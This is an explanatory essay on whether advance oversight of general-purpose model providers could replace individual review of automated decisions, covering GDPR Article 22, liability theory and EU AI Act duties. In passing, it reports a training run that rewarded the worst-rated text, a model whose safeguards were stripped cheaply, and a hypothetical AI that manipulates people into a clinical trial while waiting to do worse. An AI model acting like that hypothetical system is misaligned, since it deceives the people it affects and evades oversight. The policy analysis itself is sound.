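# Replacing individual review of AI decisions with advance oversight of model providers

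## What individual review rights do and why they stop short of model providers

Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person by technical means, without a human seriously weighing the outcome. Lenders use it to refuse credit, ride-hailing platforms to suspend drivers, and employers to sort job applications. Several legal systems give people an individual review right, which lets them contest such a decision and have a human reconsider it. The European Union has had a version since 1995. Brazil's data protection law has included a right to request a review since 2018.

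Individual review rights are directed at the organisation that made the decision, which often did not build the AI it used. A fairly small number of companies train general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. A flaw in one such model can affect the decisions of many unconnected organisations. One proposed response is to oversee model providers in advance, through risk duties, inspections, licences and audits. Whether that could replace a right to review depends on what the right does for the person who holds it.

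### Article 22 of the GDPR

The standard example of an individual review right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing.

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

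The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so if any human involvement were enough to escape it, a company could pay someone to click "approve". EU data protection authorities ruled that out in 2017 guidance, which Rijo quotes as requiring involvement that is "not a token review". For example, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

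Article 22 does not rule out automated decisions altogether. An organisation may make them when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must offer at least three safeguards:

- human intervention on the part of the controller, which is the GDPR's name for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data;
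- a chance for the person to express their point of view;
- a chance to contest the decision.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that human intervention and contestation are different, and that the right to contest is the highest of the individual review rights. For example, an employee who reruns the same check and confirms the result has, in a sense, intervened, but without engaging with anything the affected person said.

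To contest a decision, people also need to know something about how it was made. Other articles of the GDPR therefore require controllers to disclose their use of automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo notes that a company can no longer refuse by claiming a trade secret and must instead submit that claim to an authority or a court.

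Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition, which a company breaks simply by making the decision outside the exceptions, or a right that has no effect until someone invokes it. The choice has far-reaching consequences for the people concerned, companies and public authorities, according to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022). The 2017 guidance favoured the prohibition, and so did the Dutch data protection authority in 2026 when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Uber has appealed. Article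 22 can therefore be enforced, though slowly, and in this case it was enforced against the company that made the decisions.

The European Commission has proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would loosen the contract exception. At present, a company will find it harder to argue that automation was necessary if a human could have decided equally well. Under the proposal, Turki explains, a human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat that argument. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, does not expect Parliament's before February 2027. The existing text stands until the two agree.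 The United Kingdom has already changed its law, which since February 2026 has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

### The chain behind a rejection

At least two organisations usually stand between a general-purpose model and the affected person. The provider develops the model and places it on the market. A downstream provider, usually another company, builds a product on it, and a deployer uses that product. The affected person is anyone whose interests the output affects, even if they never used the product.

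Suppose an employer buys a screening product from a software firm. The firm built it on another company's general-purpose model, adding instructions for reading CVs and a scale for scoring them. The product scores one applicant below the employer's threshold, and a rejection goes out automatically without anyone at the employer having read the CV.

The applicant has a fairly good position against the employer. Recruiting without human intervention is one of the preamble's examples, and the employer is plainly a controller because it chose to use applicants' data to fill a post and chose the tool. If the employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can ask for human review, explain the two-year gap in the CV, and contest the result.

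The software firm is a harder case. A vendor that handles CVs only on an employer's instructions is not usually a controller. But in a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that one company's score can be an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. The applicant could argue that a screening score plays the same role in hiring. The analogy is imperfect, because a credit bureau compiles scores for its own business, while the software firm may only supply a tool that the employer runs on its own applicants.

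The Article 22 review right does not extend to the model's provider, because the provider has made no decision about the applicant. It set no hiring criteria and probably does not know that the applicant exists. Even if the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider is ordinarily processing the CV on a customer's behalf. Other legal routes may cover the provider.

But the provider may well be at fault. Perhaps the model learned from its training data to penalise career gaps, which would count against people who have cared for children or sick relatives. A recruiter who reviews the applicant's file can reverse that one rejection but cannot retrain the model, and may not recognise a pattern from a single case. Meanwhile, another employer using a different product built on the same model keeps making the same mistake about other people.

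Some research tries to address this at the design stage. *From Stem to Stern* (2024), a paper on contestability along AI value chains, contrasts legal scholars' work on a right to contest with the work of design researchers, who want developers and end users to be able to dispute systems from the outset. That kind of design has to start before there is any applicant to complain, and Article 22 gives applicants no way to demand it from the provider.

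### Before or after, and accountable to whom

Ex ante oversight means rules and checks that apply before harm occurs, usually before a company releases a model. An ex post remedy is correction, compensation or punishment afterwards. Article 22's safeguards help a person after a decision, but if the article is a prohibition, it also binds the company beforehand. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, took that view of Uber's deactivations. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes her as saying they "should first have been reviewed by a human".

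Systemic oversight means overseeing a whole model, or its provider's processes, rather than single decisions. It is different from systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Testing whether the screening product turns down women more often than men is systemic oversight, but a biased hiring product is not by itself a systemic risk under the Act. The difference matters to the applicant because a regulator could supervise systemic risk diligently and never look at recruitment.

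The term "accountability" appears in many kinds of proposals and can mean many things. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public institutions, defines it narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

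In Bovens's view, publishing information fails this test because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Consulting interested groups before making a policy also fails, since it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. Being held to account differs from merely handing over information because consequences are possible, even if none follow. The consequences also need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad administration and leave it to parliament to apply the pressure.

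The definition also applies fairly easily to companies. The employer in the example must answer the applicant's challenge, and although the applicant cannot fine anybody, a data protection authority can. The French drivers' complaints followed that path, going through a human rights organisation to the French regulator and then to the Dutch one, which had the power to punish. Article 22 gives the applicant no such path to the model's provider. The provider may still be accountable to a regulator, or to an auditor whose findings have consequences, but then the regulator or auditor, rather than the applicant, asks the questions and decides whether the answers are good enough.

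Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, while accepting that it helps prevent misconduct. This fits somewhat awkwardly with ex ante oversight, because a provider that hands over test results before release can account for how it ran the tests but not yet for the model's effects on people.

### The case against relying on individual rights

Review rights apply to the wrong company, and the technology law and policy scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that they would do much even against the right one. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), they examined the "right to an explanation" that many commentators had found in the GDPR. The rules applied only to decisions that were solely automated and had significant effects, made allowances for trade secrets, and relied in places on a non-binding preamble. People would also often not know that an algorithm had made a decision.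 Edwards and Veale worked through well-known stories of algorithmic harm and concluded that the GDPR's rights would often have been of little help to the people involved.

Part of that list is out of date, because the Court of Justice has since narrowed the trade-secret excuse. Edwards and Veale's structural objection has held up better. Data protection gives rights to individuals, while algorithmic harm typically comes from the way a system classifies groups. An explanation of the applicant's own score would not reveal how the product treats everyone else with a career gap, and it would change neither the score nor the system. They feared a "transparency fallacy", which *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes as "an illusion of remedy".

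They suggested focusing less on rights that people exercise on demand and more on building better systems from the start. They also wanted regulators, NGOs and other watchdogs to have the power to review the accuracy and bias of whole systems. The tools they pointed to came from other parts of the GDPR and included impact assessments, data protection by design, and certification. This is an early form of the case for ex ante and systemic oversight, but it stayed within data protection law, whose duties fall mainly on organisations that handle personal data and not on model builders as such.

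Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, reviewed the article in August 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review one another's work. Kaminski admired its survey of the GDPR's wider toolkit but thought that Edwards and Veale had dismissed individual transparency too lightly. The tools they preferred also need some transparency. Companies do not have to publish their impact assessments, and codes of conduct and certification depend heavily on cooperation between firms and regulators. Kaminski warned that without some public oversight, such a system risks capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or at least lacks feedback from civil society and outside experts. Her criticism does not refute the transparency fallacy, but it does mean that a move from individual rights to systemic tools leaves open who will oversee the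 regulators and firms.

The review also held that explaining a decision to the person concerned has value even if it doesn't improve the system. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) developed this idea into three distinct reasons for regulating automated decisions, which are useful for judging anything that might replace a review right.

The dignitary reason is respect for the person. In the extracts on Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance* page, Kaminski gives several versions of it: letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects, judging them by correlations with others fails to treat them as individuals, and secret profiling narrows their choices without their knowledge. The applicant could object on these grounds even if the rejection was correct.

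The justificatory reason concerns whether a decision rests on legitimate grounds. A human can consider more of the circumstances when ignoring them would be unfair. Kaminski's example is a driver speeding to the hospital. Similarly, the applicant's career gap might predict something about performance and still be a poor reason to reject someone who spent those two years nursing a parent.

The instrumental reason is to reduce errors and bias. Kaminski says it dominates the debate, and it usually leads to systemic measures such as technical requirements, audits and oversight boards. Kaminski holds that no single approach can meet all three concerns, and therefore proposes "binary governance", which combines individual rights with systemic regulation. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) found that ex ante rules dominated recent American proposals, and they likewise want a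 right to contest in addition to such rules.

The reasons overlap in practice. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a paper on AI in courtrooms, finds that a litigant's challenge is valuable both for correcting errors and for respecting the litigant's dignity, and the applicant's objection could do both. But objections help find errors only when people notice that something went wrong and take the trouble to object, and even then the reviewer sees one file at a time.

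## When preventing harm works better than reviewing decisions one by one

An organisation that makes many decisions can wait for people to object to its mistakes, or it can check its own decisions and fix what causes the errors. American lawyers debated this choice for welfare benefits in the 1970s.

### From hearings to quality control

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, doubted that hearings would make benefit decisions much more accurate overall. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), he argued that many claimants never appeal, and that a successful appeal does little to change how an office handles later cases. He concluded that fair procedure should include quality control by management. An agency would sample its own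 decisions, measure how many were wrong and correct the causes, which would also help claimants who never complained.

That claim can be tested. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 500,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board picked draft decisions at random and had a team of elite attorneys correct their legal errors, but courts were no less likely to send those cases back than the rest. Ames and colleagues concluded that the Board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress. The programme was narrower than Mashaw's proposal, since it corrected individual drafts rather than tracing errors to a cause. Still, it shows that an organisation can run quality control for years without improving its decisions.

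Automation makes Mashaw's idea more attractive because a software mistake recurs in every similar case. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) noted that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that courts and the public cannot review these changes. Citron proposed quality control in which officials investigate the system themselves, but expected it to replace only part of what adversarial procedures had done.

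In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked whether anyone should have such a right at all. Huq wrote mainly about decisions by the state. American courts, Huq observed, ask whether a process keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all its cases, rather than promising each person a correct decision. Huq thought machine learning would often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, whom Huq cites, estimated that relying on a model in domestic violence cases could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and people then found far fewer of them.

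Huq's article also contains a good example in favour of individual review. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq did not deny that such cases happen, but thought that individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard" and that frequent auditing could work better. Huq also thought it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct an imbalance of power with large organisations by exercising a right.

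Huq's tentative alternative was a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. It would still be an individual right, enforceable in court. But the job applicant from the earlier example sees only one rejection, so in practice somebody would have to audit the screening product before the applicant could use the right. Industry standards may also be low, and Huq left the detailed requirements for later work.

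Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) compared 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of the research suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and training reduces the problem without removing it. Green and Huq disagree about deference, since Huq had found no strong evidence of it with machine learning a year earlier.

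Green's second complaint was that human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result. Green proposed institutional oversight in its place, in two stages:

- The agency justifies in writing its decision to use the algorithm at all. If it plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must show by experiment that they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it.
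- The public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model was a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

Green would prohibit some uses no matter how accurate the tool is, and would allow more automation in others where the algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

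This evidence only partly applies to individual review rights. Green was writing about officials who look at an algorithm's output as it arrives, often with no other information. A reviewer under Article 22 is responding to an objection and may learn something new, such as the reason for a two-year career gap. Green's proposal also binds the agency that uses an algorithm (the deployer), not the company that built it. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) is harsher about Article 22 itself, concluding that the right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes additional or alternative legal mechanisms to foster "human agency", so even this severe critic is not arguing only for fewer errors.

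### Counting errors

A hypothetical example compares prevention with review. Suppose employers using one screening product make 1,000,000 decisions in a year and 5% of them are wrong. Under review, people contest 10% of the wrong decisions, and reviewers correct 80% of those. Under prevention, a change to the product cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%.

| Hypothetical case | Errors corrected or prevented | Errors remaining |
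|---|---|---|
| No review and no change | 0 | 50,000 |
| Review only | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| Change to the product only | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 13,200 | 36,800 |

When the change is combined with individual review, it prevents 10,000 wrong decisions and leaves 40,000. People contest 4,000 of those, and reviewers correct 3,200. Together, the change and review prevent or correct 13,200 wrong decisions. This is 800 fewer than the sum of their separate effects, because some people who would have won a review no longer need one.

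The general rule is simple. Let *E* be the number of wrong decisions, *c* the share of them that people contest, *s* the share of contested errors that reviewers correct, and *r* the proportion of errors that prevention removes. Then:

- review corrects *E × c × s* errors;
- prevention avoids *E × r* errors;
- both together deal with *E × (r + (1 − r) × c × s)*.

Prevention therefore avoids more wrong decisions than review corrects whenever *r* is greater than *c × s*. The volume of decisions and the original error rate cancel out. In the example, *r* is 20%, since one percentage point is a fifth of five, and *c × s* is 8%. Reducing the error rate from 5% to just 4.6% would have been enough to match review. Review would match the full improvement if people contested 25% of wrong decisions instead of 10%, which clearer notices and free help might achieve.

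The rule treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out the time a person spends waiting for a correction. It also counts only net improvement, so a change that prevents 15,000 old errors and creates 5,000 new ones scores 10,000, even if the new errors all fall on people with the same unusual kind of CV. And it covers only the instrumental reason for regulating automated decisions, not respect for the person or the legitimacy of the grounds. Review can also help with prevention, because someone who collects successful objections may find the flaw that needs fixing.

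### What appeal figures can and cannot show

American health insurance provides unusually good data on how often people appeal decisions. Medicare Advantage is a privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Its insurers cover some treatments only if they have approved them in advance, which is called prior authorisation. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones, so here they are evidence only about appeals.

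According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. These rates imply that insurers at least partly reversed 9.3% of all denials, or around 380,000.

The 80.7% may not hold for the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed; assuming it does would imply another 2.9 million wrongful denials. Henry (2026), in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association, makes a similar assumption about hospital and rehabilitation care, saying that many patients would likely have received treatment had they appealed. The association represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorisation.

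The inference fails because people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. They or their doctors probably have stronger cases or better records than those who give up. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document. To learn about the denials nobody appealed, someone has to sample from all denials.

The US health department's inspector general had experts review a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a lot of people if the rate holds across millions of denials, but it is far below 80%.

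The 13% figure shows why low appeal rates alone do not prove that review misses most mistakes. The 9.3% above is a share of all denials, whereas *c × s* in the rule is a share of the wrong ones. If only 13% of the 2024 denials had been wrong, and every reversal had corrected one of them, appeals would have fixed about 71% of the errors. This is not an estimate, since the figures come from different years and a reversal based on a new document may not correct an error in the original decision.

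Results also vary widely by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covered admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. A companion HHS OIG report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered inpatient rehabilitation and hospitals for longer stays.

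| Denials | Share appealed | Appeals reversed | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 (Henry) | about a third | 36% | about 12% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 (Henry) | about a third | 43% | about 14% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 (KFF) | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

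Job applicants may do worse than any of these patients, who often have a doctor to argue for them.

The 2019 sample also contains some of the best evidence for prevention. One common cause of wrongful denials was that insurers applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. A single criterion like that can cause many denials, and removing it would help everyone affected. In 2023 the federal government told insurers that, starting with the 2024 plan year, prior authorisation could not make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare. The share of requests denied still rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. A denial is not necessarily an error, and some insurers had stopped requiring approval for certain services, which changes the mix of requests, so the rise does not show that the rule failed. It does show why *r* has to be measured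 rather than assumed from the existence of a rule.

### When the threat of paying is not enough

The arithmetic assumes that somebody makes the upstream change. A private company might do so because it expects to pay for the harm it causes, in which case regulation may add little. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation is the better way to control a risk. Liability here means having to compensate victims after an accident. Steven Shavell is an economist at Harvard Law School, and the framework was meant for accidents in general:

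- **Knowledge.** If companies understand a risk better than the authorities do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that could never pay for the full harm has too little to lose, which favours regulation.
- **Escape from suit.** The same is true if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or its source is hard to trace.
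- **Administrative cost.** Courts become involved only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike.

A company may take too few precautions if it could escape suit or be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose an accident would cause harm *h*, the company would have to pay with probability *q*, and it could pay at most *a*. Its expected bill for an accident is then *q × min(h, a)*, where *min* means the smaller of the two amounts. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by *d* is worth taking for society if it costs less than *d × h*, but the company gains from it only if it costs less than *d × q × min(h, a)*. The company will therefore skip any precaution whose cost falls between those two amounts, even though society would benefit from it.

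For example, suppose a company could spend $2 million on tests that would reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The tests would avoid $3 million of expected harm, so they are worth the money. But if victims can make the company pay only half the time, the tests save it just $1.5 million. If it would always have to pay but has only $40 million, they save it $1.2 million. In both cases, the company does better financially by not testing.

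A regulator, however, may not know how large a risk is or what would reduce it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell modeled this problem mathematically alongside the weaknesses of liability. Either liability or regulation could be the better choice, but using both was generally better than using one alone. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) reaches a related conclusion about taxes on risky activity. It argues that liability should be used fully because companies then pay only for harm that occurs, while a tax requires the state to estimate harm in advance. The tax should only make up for the cases in which nobody would sue.

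In 1990, the economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine regulation and liability. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Companies cannot be sure how much care a court will require, so they may take too little or too much. A minimum safety rule can correct the shortfall. Regulation and liability then complement each other, and the regulator can set its minimum lower than it would without liability.

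### General-purpose models and the case for regulating the technology

Shavell's factors do not clearly favour either liability or regulation for general-purpose models. Providers know the most about how they trained and tested a model, which favours liability. But they do not fully understand their models, and a regulator that sees several companies' test results may learn things that no single provider knows. Administrative cost is also a weaker objection to regulation than usual, because there are relatively few providers of the underlying models and one examination can cover a model that many deployers use.

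The other two factors depend on the kind of harm. A large provider could easily compensate our job applicant, but the applicant probably doesn't know which model was involved, would struggle to prove that it caused the rejection, and has lost too little to justify an expensive lawsuit. After a catastrophe, finding a claimant would usually be less of a problem than collecting damages, which could exceed everything the company owns. These are two separate arguments for advance oversight, and a regulator that concentrates on catastrophes may not address the small harms that no one sues over.

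Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) make both arguments in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. By "systemic" they mean regulating AI as a technology, including during research and development, which goes further than overseeing finished models. They mainly argue against the view, which an IBM representative put to Congress, that lawmakers should regulate only applications of AI, such as making credit decisions or screening job applicants.

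They think this would fail partly because some risks come with the technology wherever people use it. For instance, a system that sorts people using historical data will tend to reproduce past discrimination. Separate laws for every use would be slow to write and would leave gaps, especially for unforeseen harms. A general-purpose model is also hard to contain after release, because people can easily copy it and adapt it to uses the provider never intended. They are equally doubtful about enforcement afterwards. Courts have limited resources, harm can be hard to trace to a particular company, and penalties may come late or be too small to deter anyone.

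Arbel and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI training run in which a coding mistake reversed the signal that rewarded good output. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the text that human raters had been told to score lowest, and the researchers noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues say that regulators should treat such an event as a major accident. Reviewing individual decisions could not have prevented it. But the researchers found the mistake themselves, so the example is better evidence that training can go badly wrong than that outside oversight would have caught the mistake.

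Another example complicates their own proposal. Researchers took a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train and removed its safeguards against helping with dangerous viruses for about $200. This supports the case for intervening before release. But it also means a model can pass every check and behave very differently once someone modifies it, so approval before release cannot be the only protection.

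For catastrophic risks, Arbel and colleagues recommend a "maximin" approach, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Critics will object that this could sacrifice very large benefits to avoid an unlikely disaster. They reply that regulation is not a ban, that governments could relax it in an emergency, and that avoiding extinction justifies giving up a great deal. Maximin has little bearing on job applications, because anyone with the right data can measure how often a hiring product makes mistakes, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

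### Could liability deter a catastrophe?

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues for fixing liability law rather than relying on detailed safety rules. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on others. Similarly, an AI company that ran the standard tests may escape liability even if releasing the model was a bad idea. Weil would apply strict liability, the rule for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This would make use of what providers know about their own models, which a regulator might have to guess.

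Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of harms too large to pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system would have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

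Spreading the cost of a catastrophe over near misses works only if near misses are common. If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe, and a company or its insurer can pay at most *M* for each one, the payments can cover harm of up to *n × M*. If *M* were $10 billion, 1,000 near misses would cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, but ten would cover only $100 billion. The dollar figures are hypothetical, but the ratios come from Weil, who accepts that at ten to one even punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks, and that society might then need a regulator to approve models in advance.

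Courts would also have to estimate the damage from a disaster that did not happen, which requires much of the knowledge that Weil thinks regulators lack. Weil concedes that liability deals poorly with long chains of causation and harms spread across society, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. The scheme would do little for a wrongly rejected applicant. Higher damages would make some lawsuits worthwhile, but the applicant would still have to discover that the model was at fault.

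### What a provider cannot see

A different objection to overseeing providers is that they do not know the setting in which a decision takes place. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a provider may be the best judge of a model's dangers and still be badly placed to judge a particular action, because it may not know the local rules, the contracts or the customer's approval process. Wang would therefore leave the final say over important actions to the organisation that deploys the system and bears the consequences. The paper comes from a company and promotes a governance scheme that Wang had proposed earlier, so Wang has a stake in favouring deployers. Wang still accepts strong controls on providers to address the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models, since deployers may not be able to detect those in time.

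The objection is stronger for hiring. A two-year career gap may matter for a surgeon who needs recent practice but be irrelevant for an accountant. If a provider trained its model to ignore all career gaps, it would remove an unfair penalty for the accountant but also a legitimate consideration for the surgeon. The employer is better placed to know the difference, but it has no particular incentive to look for errors that don't harm it.

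Missing context also changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose only a quarter of the wrong rejections come from the model, and the rest come from the software firm's scoring scale, the employer's threshold or mistakes in the data. In the hypothetical example, review corrected 8% of all errors. To match that, the provider would have to prevent 32% of its model's errors. If the model caused only 5% of all errors, even eliminating every one of them would prevent fewer errors than review corrects. A recruiter who reconsiders an application can correct a mistake from any of these sources, but only if the applicant asks for a review.

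## Risk duties on the providers of the largest models

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the companies that train general-purpose models, however their customers use those models. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most advanced ones must also look for and reduce systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

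### Which models the stricter rules cover

The stricter rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No single test can establish that, so the Act uses the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) basic calculations, called floating-point operations. That figure was unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026.

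A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may arrive well before training ends. When it gives notice, the provider can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to substantiate this claim and allows the Commission to reject it.

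The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, computing and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A fairly modest model used in many hiring products could therefore qualify in principle.

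### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains four duties for all providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
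- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The second duty is the most useful for the rejected job applicant from the earlier example, although the applicant never sees the information. If the provider knows that its model marks people down for career gaps, it should tell the software firm that builds the screening product, which could then correct for it. But a provider that has never looked for the problem has nothing to pass on. The documentation for authorities must describe methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable, but Article 53 does not require the provider to remove a bias it finds.

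The software firm does not normally take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. Writing instructions for reading CVs is not nearly enough to make the firm a provider.

### The added duties and the Code of Practice

*Article 55*, a copy of the law on the website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

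Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or persuade the Commission that it complies in some other way. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

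In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and neither it nor any of the large Chinese developers was on the 2026 list. These developers have the same legal duties as the signatories, but they have made no commitments under the Code that the Commission can check them against.

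### Following one model through the Code

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code plans a model above the threshold, and the software firm intends to build its next screening product on that model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the steps the provider must take.

The provider first writes a framework describing how it handles systemic risk across all its models. For each risk, it sets tiers, defined mainly by a model's capabilities, and describes the protections each tier would need. It also estimates when its future models will reach a higher tier than any has so far. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

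Next, the provider identifies the model's risks and writes scenarios for how each might lead to harm. Staff then analyse the risks by reviewing research and past incidents, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate".

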